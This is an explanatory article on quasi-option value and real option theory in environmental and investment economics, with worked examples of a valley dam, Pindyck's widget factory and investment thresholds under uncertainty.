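# Quasi-Option Value and Real Options: When Keeping Options Open Is Rational

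## What is an option worth, and why would anyone need a yardstick for it?

Quasi-option value, a measure from environmental economics, is the benefit of delaying an irreversible step when the delay leaves time to learn something that could change the decision. Analysts apply a close relative from investment theory, real option value, to factories and other projects that tie up money permanently. Both measures help people judge how open to keep their options and how much to give up to do so, and notice when they are giving up more than an option can be expected to return.

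The usual example is a planner who must decide whether to dam a wild valley. The dam would produce electricity but drown the valley, and nobody yet knows what the valley is worth. That uncertainty can be large. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe a wild perennial relative of maize found in a remote Mexican mountain area slated for development. They estimated that if breeders could cross it with the farmed crop, American growers might save about $4 billion a year in seed and ploughing. They called the figure highly conjectural, and a planner assessing the area before the discovery would have had no figure at all.

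Damming the valley is an irreversible step, one that removes later choices or that people can undo only at a high cost. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. A planner cares about whether anyone could later repair the consequences. Fisher and Krutilla illustrate this with the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. A legislature that has reserved the geysers for visitors can always repeal the law and drill for geothermal power, but it cannot restore Old Faithful once drilling has drained the underground pressure. Removing a dam decades later would not restore the original valley either, because sediment settles in the reservoir and the soaked banks may slide, which changes the ground and what grows on it.

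### Where the ordinary rule goes wrong

Some invented figures illustrate the ordinary calculation. There are two periods, now and later, and construction costs are ignored. In the first period, the dam would bring in 10 million dollars more than the untouched valley. In the second, the dam would be worth 100 million. The valley would be worth 160 million in the second period if a survey of its plants and wildlife finds something valuable, and 20 million if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the valley's expected value, the average weighted by probability, is 90 million. Money received later is also worth less than money today. The discount factor, γ, is what one dollar received next period is worth now, here 0.9.

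The net present value (NPV) of the dam is the expected discounted gain from building now compared with never building. Here it is 10 + 0.9 × (100 − 90), or 19 million. Standard cost-benefit practice is to go ahead when the NPV is positive, so the planner builds.

The planner could also leave the valley alone for one period, read the survey, and then decide. If the valley turns out to be worth 160 million, the planner preserves it and gains nothing over never building. If it turns out to be worth 20 million, the planner builds the dam and gains 80 million. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected gain is 40 million, or 36 million after discounting. Waiting therefore beats building now by 17 million, even though building now looked like a good project and waiting gives up the dam's extra income in the first period.

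Waiting is better here only because there will be a survey, its findings could change the decision, and the dam cannot be undone for free. Without the survey, a planner who waits will build later on the old average, for a gain of 0.9 × 10, or 9 million, which is less than the 19 million from building now. A survey that could not change the decision would not justify waiting either. If the valley were going to be worth either 95 or 85 million, for example, the dam would be the better choice in both cases. If the survey could change the decision but a crew could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, the planner should build at once, collect the 10 million, and remove the dam if the valley turns out to be worth more. That plan is worth 46 million in expectation. With free restoration, there is no reason to wait, however uncertain the valley's worth.

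Waiting is worth 36 million more than never building, and this value has two parts. Nine million comes from being able to build later, even without a survey. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls this the simple option value (SOV). The other 27 million is the quasi-option value (QOV), which comes from being able to use what the survey finds. Real option value is the value of being free to act now or later, with learning, minus the value of having to act now or never. Here it is 36 − 19, or 17 million.

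Analysts have used this rule despite its obvious flaw partly out of habit. Replacing an uncertain future benefit with its average, and assuming that nothing more will be learned about it, simplifies the arithmetic. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) concedes that the practice may look irrational, but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have followed it.

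### From Hells Canyon to real options

The economists who found the gap were thinking of Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States. It is the deepest gorge in North America, and power companies and government agencies fought for years over who would dam it. John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, had compared the rival schemes in a 1958 book he wrote with Otto Eckstein. According to Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, the book treated the beauty of the wilderness as something outside economics, and Krutilla came to regret that.

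Krutilla's 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered" argued that if people would be poorer for losing a landscape, that loss is a cost of the dam like any other, even if they will never visit and merely want the place to exist. He also pointed out that a society can still develop a valley after preserving it, but cannot get the landscape back after developing it. In the same year, the US Supreme Court sent the licence for another Hells Canyon dam back to the federal regulator, with orders to consider whether any dam there was in the public interest. Krutilla appeared before the regulator as an expert in 1969.

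*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972), which grew out of this work, shows how much irreversibility can matter and what was still missing. A traditional analysis valued the dam at $2.9 million a year. The fishing and hunting it would displace were worth about $900,000 in the first year, so a simple comparison strongly favors the dam. Fisher and colleagues then allowed for better technology, which would keep making other sources of electricity cheaper and so reduce the dam's advantage, and for growing demand for wilderness. Under their middle assumptions, the canyon needed to yield only about $80,000 in its first year to be worth more than the dam over the long run. They concluded that the canyon should be left as it was.

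The planner in Fisher and colleagues' model learns nothing over time, though. The dam's relative worth falls along a path the planner can foresee, so there is no reason to wait, and the best policy is to build immediately or not at all. They did note that a planner could revise a decision to preserve if energy costs changed unexpectedly, but they did not estimate the value of that flexibility.

Two papers in 1974 independently identified the value of keeping an option open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of going ahead with a project, and they named this value quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who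 replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps more often than they should. Both results hold for a risk-neutral decision maker, one who cares only about the expected value and would be equally happy with 50 dollars for certain or an even chance of 100, so waiting can be worthwhile even without risk aversion.

Investment theorists worked on the same problem, but for them the thing that nobody can recover is money. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) starts from the fact that firms cannot recover most investment spending but can usually delay it while they wait for news about prices and costs. A firm with a project in hand is therefore like the holder of a financial option, who has the right but not the duty to buy at a set price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book brought this approach to a wide audience. Dixit and Pindyck's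 measure is not quite the same as quasi-option value, as the dam figures above suggest. Fisher's 1997 paper tried to show that the two were the same, and Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with clearing the matter up in 2005.

### An older "option value"

Quasi-option value is called "quasi" because the name "option value" was already taken. In *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, Weisbrod (1964) examined services, such as national parks, hospitals and urban transit, that a private owner might close for lack of paying customers even though society would benefit from keeping them open. Many people who are not using a hospital this year would still pay something to have it available if they need it. Fees charged to patients don't collect that money, and once the hospital has closed, it may be very expensive to reopen.

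Later economists settled on a definition of what such people are paying for. According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, it is the most a person would pay now to secure future access, minus the benefit they can expect from it on average. Suppose a hiker has an even chance of wanting to visit the valley next year, and a visit would be worth 40 dollars to her beyond what it costs. Her expected benefit is 20 dollars. If she would pay 23 dollars now for guaranteed access, her option value in Weisbrod's sense is 3 dollars.

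The 3 dollars come from risk aversion, according to the research that Graham-Tomasi (1993) reports in *Quasi-Option Value*. She pays a little over the average to be rid of a gamble, much as people do when they buy insurance. She learns nothing between paying and going that could improve a decision. This premium can also be negative. Suppose she would stay at home only in a year when she had lost her job. Paying in advance would then hurt most in exactly the year when she got nothing for it, so she might offer less than 20 dollars. Quasi-option value can't be negative in this way, at least when the information arrives whatever the planner does, because a planner is free to ignore a survey. It would also exist for a planner who did not mind risk.

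Writers have since dropped the "quasi" often enough to cause confusion. Readers can tell the two values apart by what would make each disappear. Weisbrod's option value disappears if people stop minding risk, while quasi-option value disappears when there is nothing left to learn.

### Calculating, or minding?

According to Fisher and Krutilla, a central postulate of welfare economics is that more choice is a gain and less choice a loss. This leaves open whether people gain from what they do with the extra choice or from the pleasure of having it, and an observer can easily confuse the two.

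Suppose a district council owns the valley and faces the same figures as the planner. A power company offers it a $25 million bonus for signing a building contract today. Signing would be worth $19 million + $25 million, or $44 million, while waiting is worth $36 million. The council turns the money down, and its members give speeches about the district's right to decide for itself.

The instrumental value of an option is how much it adds to the expected outcome, given the goals and beliefs of the agent (whoever or whatever is choosing). For the council, the option of deciding later adds 17 million. It gave up 25 million to keep that option, so it made an excess payment of 8 million. An obvious explanation is that the council places an intrinsic value on choice, meaning that it values choosing beyond any effect on the outcome. It may have an autonomy drive, a motive to keep control and freedom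 of choice that does not depend on calculating later benefits. Or the offer itself may have provoked reactance, a term Jack Brehm introduced to psychology in 1966 for the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or removed.

The yardstick helps an observer tell whether a council refuses an offer out of love of freedom or because it has calculated what its options are worth. Speeches about freedom don't settle this, since a calculating council might make the same ones. Refusing a bonus of 10 million wouldn't have settled it either, because both kinds of council would have done so. Only offers above 17 million separate them, because a calculating council would accept. For the same reason, a refusal that the calculation fully explains is no evidence that the council lacks a drive for autonomy. It may have the drive but never have had to give up money for it.

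An excess payment doesn't prove that the drive exists either, because the figure of 17 million rests on the observer's guess about what the council believes. If the council thinks the valley will be worth either 180 million or nothing, instead of 160 or 20, its expected worth is still 90 million and the NPV of building now is still 19 million. But waiting is now worth 45 million, so the option adds 26 million and the council would be right to refuse. The wider spread of possible values could therefore explain a refusal that looked like a passion for self-government. The council might also have made a mistake, or doubted that the company would pay.

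An observer could also misread its goals. Some people oppose a dam because they love the valley, and they would gladly sign a permanent ban on building there. Such a ban would give up the choice of whether to build, so these people aren't defending an option.

Reactance should show up slightly differently, because it depends on how the option is threatened as well as on what it is worth. For a calculating council, losing the right to decide costs 17 million, whether the cause is a landslide or a bullying company. A council driven by reactance will give up more to resist the company. But calculation can lead to the same behaviour, because a company in a great hurry may know something about the valley that the council does not, which would be a good reason to wait for the survey.

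## How much is it worth to wait for information before an irreversible step?

The invented dam example gave a quasi-option value of 27 million dollars and a simple option value of 9 million. Traeger uses a two-period model that covers any all-or-nothing step of this kind, such as flooding a valley or tying up money in a factory. The model can be solved by hand and gives an exact rule for when to wait.

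### Three planners and one valley

In the first period, the planner chooses x₁, which is 0 for leaving the valley alone and 1 for building the dam. The planner chooses x₂ the same way in the second period, except that a dam built in the first period still stands, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. This restriction is the model's only source of irreversibility. Welfare is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, with u₂ already discounted to the present. Here θ is the valley's worth, which the planner doesn't know at first but learns before the second period begins. E is the expected value.

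How much is it worth to leave the valley alone for now? That depends on what the planner expects to be able to do later. A planner who expects to learn θ before choosing again puts the value at

Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0,0,θ), u₂(0,1,θ)}].

This planner works out the better action for each possible θ and only then takes the average. A planner who can postpone the decision but expects no news has to do these steps the other way round, averaging first and then picking the action with the better average:

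Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0,0,θ)], E[u₂(0,1,θ)]}.

A planner who must decide now or never has no second choice to make. Leaving the valley alone means leaving it alone for good:

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0,0,θ)].

All three planners assign the same value to building at once, V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1,1,θ)], because no decisions remain after the dam is built.

In the dam example, count the untouched valley's first-period income as zero. Building at once is then worth 10 + 0.9 × 100, or 100 million. Leaving the valley alone is worth 81 million to the now-or-never planner, 90 million to the one who can postpone, and 117 million to the one who will read the survey. The quantities from the earlier example are differences between these numbers:

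- QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) = 117 − 90 = 27
- SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) = 90 − 81 = 9
- NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0) = 100 − 81 = 19

QOV and SOV both compare planners who have left the valley alone in the first period, so we can't yet tell from either whether leaving it alone was a good idea.

### Why the prospect of news cannot hurt

SOV can't be negative, because a planner who is able to build later can always decline to. The reason that QOV can't be negative is a little less obvious, and it comes down to the order in which the planner averages and chooses. These are the second-period values in the dam example, in millions and before discounting:

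| Survey result | Valley | Dam | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 160 | 100 | 160 |
| Poor | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 90 | 100 | 130 |

Without the survey, the planner can compare only the averages, so the planner builds the dam, which has the higher average of 100 million. With the survey, the planner can choose the better option in each row, which gives an average of 130 million. The QOV is the difference of 30 million, or 27 million after discounting.

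The general statement is that the expectation of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations:

E[max{A, B}] ≥ max{E[A], E[B]}.

This is true because the larger of any two uncertain quantities A and B is always at least as big as A. It is therefore at least as big on average, so E[max{A, B}] is at least E[A]. By the same argument, it is at least E[B], so it is at least the larger of E[A] and E[B].

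The argument isn't specific to the valley example. It works for any number of alternatives and any way of averaging over cases, as long as the agent picks the best alternative in each case and loses nothing by having the choice. Adding alternatives also can't lower the expected maximum, so if an engineer proposed a small weir as a third possibility, the numbers in the last column would either rise or stay the same.

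Economists usually derive the same result from Jensen's inequality, which applies to curves that bend upwards, as Mäler and Fisher do in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*. Suppose we plot the informed planner's payoff against what the valley turns out to be worth. Up to 100 million, the line is flat because the planner builds the dam and gets 100 million regardless. Above that, the line rises one for one because the planner keeps the valley. When a line bends upwards, the average of its heights at several points is at least its height at the average point. Here, the two differ only if the valley's possible values fall on both sides of 100 million.

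The wider spread of 180 million or nothing made waiting more attractive to the council, raising the better-of-two average to 140 million and the QOV to 36 million. The council gets the full improvement in the good case, and a less valuable valley in the bad case makes no difference because it can build the dam instead.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, expresses the same quantity in a more memorable form. When building looks better on average, QOV is the discounted chance that the planner would later want to undo the dam, times the loss from being unable to. For the dam, that is 0.9 × ½ × (160 − 100), or 27 million, as before. When preserving looks better on average, QOV is the discounted expected gain from learning that the planner should build after all.

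### When the news is worth nothing

QOV is zero if there is no uncertainty, if nobody will learn anything before the second decision, or if the news could not change what the planner does. Graham-Tomasi points out that in this last case the ordinary value of information is also zero.

The last condition matters more when surveys can be wrong. In the basic model, the planner learns θ exactly. Mäler and Fisher describe a more general version in which the planner receives a signal and updates the probabilities using Bayes' theorem.

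Suppose the survey is right 80% of the time, whether the valley's worth is high or low. After a good report, the planner expects the valley to be worth 0.8 × 160 + 0.2 × 20, or 132 million, and preserves it. After a poor report, the expected worth is 48 million, so the planner builds, which is worth 100 million. The average over the two reports is 116 million, which is 16 million more than building regardless of the report. After discounting, the QOV is 14.4 million, about half that of a perfect survey.

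If the survey is right only 60% of the time, the QOV falls to 1.8 million. At 55% it is zero, even though the survey still provides some information. A favorable result would then raise the valley's expected value from 90 to 97 million, still less than the dam is worth, so the planner would build the dam regardless of the result. The survey has to be right more than about 57% of the time to affect the decision, and otherwise the planner has no reason to wait for it.

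### The rule for acting now

A planner who expects news should build at once if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Traeger turns this into a correction of the ordinary NPV rule by subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides. On the left that leaves NPV. On the right it leaves Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), which is QOV plus SOV. So the planner should act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

If the sum on the right is larger, waiting is better, and if the two sides are equal, the timing makes no difference. The dam's NPV is 19 million, which is less than 27 + 9 = 36 million, so the planner waits.

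The rule requires a project to do better than SOV, which has nothing to do with learning, because a planner who waits can still go ahead next period and so does not lose the whole NPV. Waiting is better if QOV is greater than NPV − SOV, which is what a delay would cost if no news were coming. For the dam, the delay costs 10 million in first-period income and the news is worth 27 million, so the planner waits. With the survey that is right 80% of the time, the news is worth 14.4 million and the planner still waits. The survey is no longer worth the delay if its accuracy is below about 73%.

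Traeger works through two examples with simpler numbers. In the first, a project costs 1 and pays either 2 or 0, with even odds. Investing now has an expected payoff of 1, equal to the cost, so NPV is 0. Postponing without news moves the same break-even gamble into the next period, so SOV is also 0. If the investor learns the payoff before deciding, she invests only in the good case and gains 2 − 1 = 1. That happens half the time, one period from now, so QOV is γ/2. The NPV rule would leave her indifferent about investing now, even though she does better by waiting for the information.

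If the good payoff in this example is only 1.5, NPV is −¼, so investing today is a mistake on NPV alone. But QOV is still γ/4. The investor shouldn't give the project away, because there is an even chance that it will turn out to be worth doing.

The second example raises the good payoff to 4, so NPV is now −1 + 2, or 1. Postponing the project without news gives the same expected gain one period later, so SOV is γ. With news, the investor gains 3 in the good case and nothing in the bad case, which is worth 3γ/2. QOV is therefore γ/2, the same as when the good payoff was 2, because in both examples the news lets her avoid spending 1 on a project that fails half the time.

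The cost of delay was zero and is now 1 − γ. Waiting is better only if γ/2 > 1 − γ, or γ > 2/3. At an interest rate of 5% a year, γ stays above 2/3 for a little over eight years. An investor should therefore wait if they expect to learn the answer next year, but invest now if learning it would take ten years.

Suppose that γ is 0.6. QOV is then 0.3 and SOV is 0.6. Their sum, 0.9, is less than the NPV of 1, so the investor should go ahead now, even though the positive QOV gives her a reason to wait and learn more.

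Irreversibility affects this comparison by lowering V(1), not by changing QOV. If the dam could be removed for free, V(1) would rise from 100 to 127 million, above the 117 million from waiting, but the survey would be just as useful as before.

### What Arrow and Fisher proved

The 1974 theorem is about the mistake a planner makes by ignoring future information. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of it or none. Information arrives whatever the planner does, and the conclusion might not hold if only building could produce it.

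A planner who ignores the news compares Vᵖ(0) with V(1). For the dam, these are 90 and 100, so the planner builds. The right comparison is between Vˡ(0) and V(1). Since V(1) is the same in both comparisons and Vˡ(0) is never below Vᵖ(0), taking account of the news can only move the decision towards preserving. Some projects are therefore worth starting immediately only if no news is coming.

Fisher and Krutilla retell Arrow and Fisher's original argument in terms of a subsidy. A planner who ignores the survey would weigh the two choices as an informed one would if paid Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the QOV, to preserve the valley. A tax of the same size on development would work equally well. A tax of 27 million lowers the value of building from 100 million to 73 million. That is 17 million less than the 90 million this planner expects from preserving the valley, and this difference equals the true advantage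 of waiting. Henry arrived at a similar quantity separately. Graham-Tomasi describes Henry's "irreversibility effect" as the reduction in the expected net benefit of development once the planner recognizes uncertainty and learning.

The theorem is easy to overstate. The economist A. M. Freeman questioned it in 1984, arguing among other things that QOV need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that he had confused QOV with the net benefit of preserving, Vˡ(0) − V(1), which can be negative even when QOV is positive. In Traeger's second example, with γ at 0.6, QOV is 0.3 and the net benefit of waiting is −0.1. Fisher and Hanemann also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed irreversible steps are always wrong. Irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, and the planner then compares the remaining benefits with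 the costs.

They did agree with Freeman that QOV isn't a separate benefit to estimate and add to the others, like the value of fishing or clean water. It comes out of an analysis that already allows for later decisions. In a later book quoted in the OECD's chapter on quasi-option value, Freeman and colleagues write that a planner who already plans ahead properly has no reason to calculate QOV, because the planner knows the best decision without it.

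The OECD chapter also uses the term for a different quantity: how much more waiting is worth than the better of building now and preserving forever. Under that definition, the dam's figure is 17 million rather than 27 million, so it helps to check which definition a writer is using.

The all-or-nothing assumption matters too. Fisher and Krutilla report that Hanemann showed that if the planner can develop any fraction of the valley, the prospect of news does not always reduce how much the planner should develop at first. It does in several special cases. Fisher and Krutilla divide the land into plots, each with benefits that don't depend on what happens to its neighbours, and find that the planner should develop fewer plots when news is coming. They admit that this independence is one of their less plausible assumptions. Graham-Tomasi gets the same result without dividing the land, by assuming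 that each further hectare of development or wilderness adds less benefit than the one before.

### Quasi-option value and the value of information

QOV closely resembles what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do with new information than without it. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) showed that the two are distinct, and that QOV can be greater than the value of information but never less.

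The value of information is how much more the best plan with the news is worth than the best plan without it. For the dam, the best plan with the survey is to wait, which is worth 117 million, and the best plan without it is to build now, which is worth 100 million, so the survey is worth 17 million. QOV is 10 million higher because it compares waiting with the survey to waiting without it, even though a planner without the survey would do better to build.

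Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, compare QOV with the value of information in each possible case. If the planner would wait with or without news, the two are equal. If the planner would wait only because news is coming, as with the dam, QOV is larger than the value of information. If the planner would build immediately in any case, the news is worth nothing because it will arrive too late to use, but QOV can still be positive. In Traeger's second example, when γ is 0.6, QOV is 0.3, but the investor should pay nothing for a promise to reveal the payoff next period.

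If the valley won't be surveyed unless the planner commissions it, the planner should therefore pay up to 17 million for the survey, not 27 million. An observer who used QOV as the limit would also fail to notice that the council gave up too much by turning down 25 million.

### How large is it in practice?

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper estimates a QOV for the Mexican mountain area where botanists found the perennial relative of maize. They take the point of view of a planner in 1976, the year before the discovery, and many of their figures are assumptions. Preserving the area has a 25% chance of producing any benefit from a new crop, up to $6.82 billion, while developing it has a 90% chance of producing a benefit, up to $7 billion. On average, the future benefits are $3.11 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation.

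The quasi-option value is $328 million even though development looks about four times as good as preservation, because preservation may turn out to be the better use, and a planner who has kept the area can still choose it. A planner who accounts for this would develop in the first period only for a gain of more than $328 million, while one who ignores it would develop for any gain.

Fisher and Hanemann also suggest asking the planner how much they would pay for information about future benefits, supposing that the area stays undeveloped for now. They warn that the answer may depend on the form of the question, because the most a planner would pay to get the information can differ from the least they would accept to go without it. The two amounts are sure to match only under special assumptions about the planner's preferences, so a gap between them isn't necessarily a sign of confusion or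 of a special attachment to keeping options open.

There are few estimates from real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justifies keeping more forest. But quasi-option value mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

A small QOV can still change a decision, as it did in Albers, Fisher and Hanemann's study of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand (summarized by Mäler and Fisher). The study split the area into four plots and considered three uses for each over three 12-year periods: preservation, small-scale farming and gathering, and irreversible conversion to permanent farms and eucalyptus plantations. Preservation might be worth more than expected if the park kept a viable elephant population, or less if tourism collapsed.

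When the researchers replaced these uncertain benefits with their averages, the best plan was to develop one of the inner plots, which would have cut the local parkland by half. When they allowed for learning, the best plan was to preserve it. The QOV was only 1.6% of the site's total value, but it changed the decision because it exceeded the difference in value between the two plans.

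## When should an investor stop waiting?

The planner in the last section waited for one survey and then knew what the valley was worth. Investors can rarely settle their uncertainty this way. Future oil and copper prices will be as uncertain next year as they are now, so a firm that waited for certainty would never build anything. It needs a rule for when to stop waiting, and investment theorists found one by treating the chance to invest as a financial option.

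### Investing uses up an option

Pindyck compares a postponable project to a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price. If the share falls, the holder lets the option lapse and loses only what it cost. Firms get their options to invest from patents, land or technical skill, and these options make up a substantial part of most firms' market value.

Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 this year. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with even odds, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so the NPV of building now is $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the NPV is $386 today, which is $86 more than building now.

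A firm that builds now gives up an option worth $386, so the full cost of the factory is $800 + $386, or $1,186, which is more than the factory is worth. The firm cannot get the option back by selling the factory if the widget price falls, because the only likely buyers are other widget makers, who would face the same low price. If the factory cost less than $642, though, the firm should build at once, because the first year's revenue would be worth more than the chance to back out.

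Selling widgets in advance at a fixed price wouldn't change the decision. It would protect the firm from a fall in the price, but the NPV of building now would still be $300. Waiting is worth more because the firm avoids building a factory that loses money.

A method from finance gives the same $386. Suppose the firm holds the investment opportunity and also borrows 8.5 widgets and sells them. If the price rises, the opportunity will be worth $850, but replacing the widgets will cost $1,275. If the price falls, the opportunity will be worth nothing and replacing the widgets will cost $425. The firm is $425 down in both cases, so the combination carries no risk and must earn the ordinary interest rate. Lenders charge $10 a year for each widget, so the combination earns that rate only if the opportunity is worth $386 today. The method needs a traded asset that moves with the project's value.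 Without such an asset, the firm has to pick its own discount rate, and Pindyck notes that no general theory identifies the correct rate.

### Why good news drops out

Ben Bernanke showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) that only the possibility of bad news makes firms wait to invest. Economists now call this the bad news principle.

List and Haigh (2010), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, give a short derivation, which they went on to test in the laboratory. A project costs C. If the firm starts now, it gets an early payoff X. Later the project pays either a high amount H, with probability p, or a low amount L, where L is less than C and C is less than H. Leaving out discounting, investing now is worth

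X + pH + (1 − p)L − C.

A firm that waits loses X, but it pays C only if the payoff turns out to be high. Waiting is therefore worth p(H − C). Subtracting this from the value of investing now leaves

X + (1 − p)(L − C),

and the firm should invest now only if this is positive.

The high payoff, H, has disappeared because if the news is good, a firm that waited will invest and get the same H, at the same cost, as a firm that invested early. The only differences are that the early firm also has X and is stuck with a losing project if the news is bad. Under Bernanke's equivalent rule, a firm should invest if the cost of delay is greater than the probability of a mistake times the size of the mistake.

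Suppose the project costs 100, the early payoff is 20 and the odds are even. If the low payoff is 70, the formula gives 20 − 15 = 5, so the firm should invest now. If the low payoff is 50, it gives −5, so the firm should wait. These decisions are the same whether the high payoff is 120 or 1,000. With a high payoff of 1,000 and a low one of 50, investing now is worth 445, but waiting is worth 450. The probability of good news, p, still matters, because a higher p makes it less likely that investing now will turn out to be a mistake.

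Discounting adds another advantage to waiting because the firm pays for the project later. Of the $86 that Pindyck's widget maker gains by waiting, $50 is the benefit of avoiding the bad outcome minus the lost first year of revenue. The other $36 comes from paying the $800 a year later if the price rises. The size of the good price still doesn't affect the gain. If the price might rise to $1,500 instead of $150, the NPV of building now would be $7,050, and waiting would still be worth $86 more.

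The principle also applies to the dam. For a builder, the bad news is that the valley is valuable. This is why, when the spread of values widened, only the rise from 160 to 180 million made the council's option worth more.

Bernanke used his result to explain why investment across a whole economy can suddenly stop. In his example, oil exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. In a simplified version, a firm has the resources for one machine that will last forever. An energy-hungry machine earns $100 a year when energy is cheap and $60 while the cartel lasts, and an efficient machine earns $80 either way. Next year the firm will learn whether the cartel has collapsed or is permanent, with even odds, and γ is 0.9. The efficient machine is worth $800 and the energy-hungry one $780. Waiting a year and then choosing the right machine is worth $810, so the firm should wait,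 even though its resources earn nothing in the meantime and either machine would make money from the first day.

In Bernanke's fuller version, people find the cartel more credible the longer it survives. Investors at first keep buying energy-intensive machines, then stop buying, and finally rush to spend all they have saved on efficient ones. One event can therefore cause a slump and then a boom. He adds that uncertainty has this effect only if people expect to learn something soon.

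### A project whose value never settles

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, dropped the assumption that the news arrives on a particular date. One of their examples is a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can estimate what the canal would be worth if it built today, but that estimate will keep changing as long as the government waits.

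In the basic model, the project's value V changes in each short period by a steady percentage, called the drift, plus a random percentage that is zero on average. This process is called geometric Brownian motion. The volatility, σ, measures the size of the random part. If σ is 20%, the change over a year will be within roughly 20 percentage points of the drift about two-thirds of the time. The investment cost I is fixed and the opportunity never expires. The firm's prospects then depend only on the project's current value, so the best policy is to invest the first time V reaches a fixed level, called the investment threshold, V*.

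Waiting also has to cost something, or the firm would wait forever. Pindyck gives the example of an apartment building. Its owner earns a return from rising property values and from rent, whereas someone who only has the option to build gets no rent. The forgone income, δ, is the rent lost each year as a fraction of the building's value. It corresponds to the dividend on a stock, which goes to shareholders but not to option holders.

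Choosing a threshold means trading a larger profit against a longer wait. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and is currently worth $100 million, so its NPV is zero. The interest rate r is 4%, δ is 4% and σ is 20%. McDonald and Siegel use a formula for what a dollar is worth today if the firm will receive it when the project first reaches V*. The answer is (V/V*)ᵇ, where b is a number that depends on r, δ and σ. Here b is 2, which gives the following results for four possible thresholds, with plant values and profits in millions:

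| Invest when the plant is worth | Profit at that time | Value today of $1 received then | Value of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $1.00 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | $0.44 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 100 | $0.25 | 25.0 |
| 300 | 200 | $0.11 | 22.2 |

The firm does best to wait until the plant is worth twice its cost. The opportunity to invest is worth $25 million today, although a standard calculation would put its value at zero.

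The general formula for the threshold is

V* = I · b/(b − 1),

where

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²].

To derive it, let F(V) be the value of the option. The option pays nothing while the firm waits, so the whole return on it has to come from its own expected growth. If that return must equal the interest rate, then F satisfies

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0.

An option on a worthless project is worth nothing, so the solution has the form F = AVᵇ, with b as above. Two more conditions determine A and V*.

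Value matching is the condition that F(V*) = V* − I. At the threshold the firm exchanges its option for the project, so the option must be worth what the firm gets by investing. Smooth pasting is the condition that F′(V*) = 1. On a graph, this means the curve for the option's value meets the straight line V − I without a corner. Multiplying the smooth pasting condition by V* gives bF(V*) = V*. Using value matching to replace F(V*) with V* − I gives b(V* − I) = V*, which rearranges to the threshold formula.

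Smooth pasting is easiest to understand by looking at thresholds that violate it. If the firm in the table invests at 150, the curve has a slope of only 0.67 where it meets the line, which has a slope of 1. If the firm waited briefly at that point, it would gain more from a small rise in the plant's value than it would lose from an equal fall, so 150 is too low. If the firm invests at 300, the curve's slope is 1.33, so the curve lies below the line just before they meet, and the firm should already have invested. The slopes are equal only at a threshold of 200.

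*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz 2004) shows that smooth pasting is the bad news principle in another form. Maoz compares investing now with waiting until annual profits are one step higher. The firm collects the same profits after that point under both plans. By waiting, it loses the profits it would have made in the meantime but pays the investment cost later, or never. Changes to the very best outcomes therefore don't affect when the firm should invest. For example, if a government caps the firm's annual profits above the level that triggers investment, the project becomes less valuable but the trigger level stays the same.

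### What moves the threshold

The next table shows how much the threshold depends on volatility and forgone income. The interest rate is 4% throughout, and the last column is for a project that costs $100 million and is currently worth the same.

| Volatility σ | Forgone income δ | b | Threshold V* | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 times cost | $25 million |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.73 times cost | $45 million |
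| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 times cost | $12 million |

Higher volatility makes the option more valuable, as a wider spread of values did for the council, but also makes the firm more reluctant to use it. Pindyck thinks this explains what oil companies did in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to drill, but spent less on developing the fields they had.

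The more income a firm forgoes by waiting, the sooner it should invest. A firm that loses 8% of the project's value for every year of delay should invest once the project is worth 39% more than it costs. If this annual loss, δ, were extremely large, waiting would be pointless and the ordinary NPV rule would be right.

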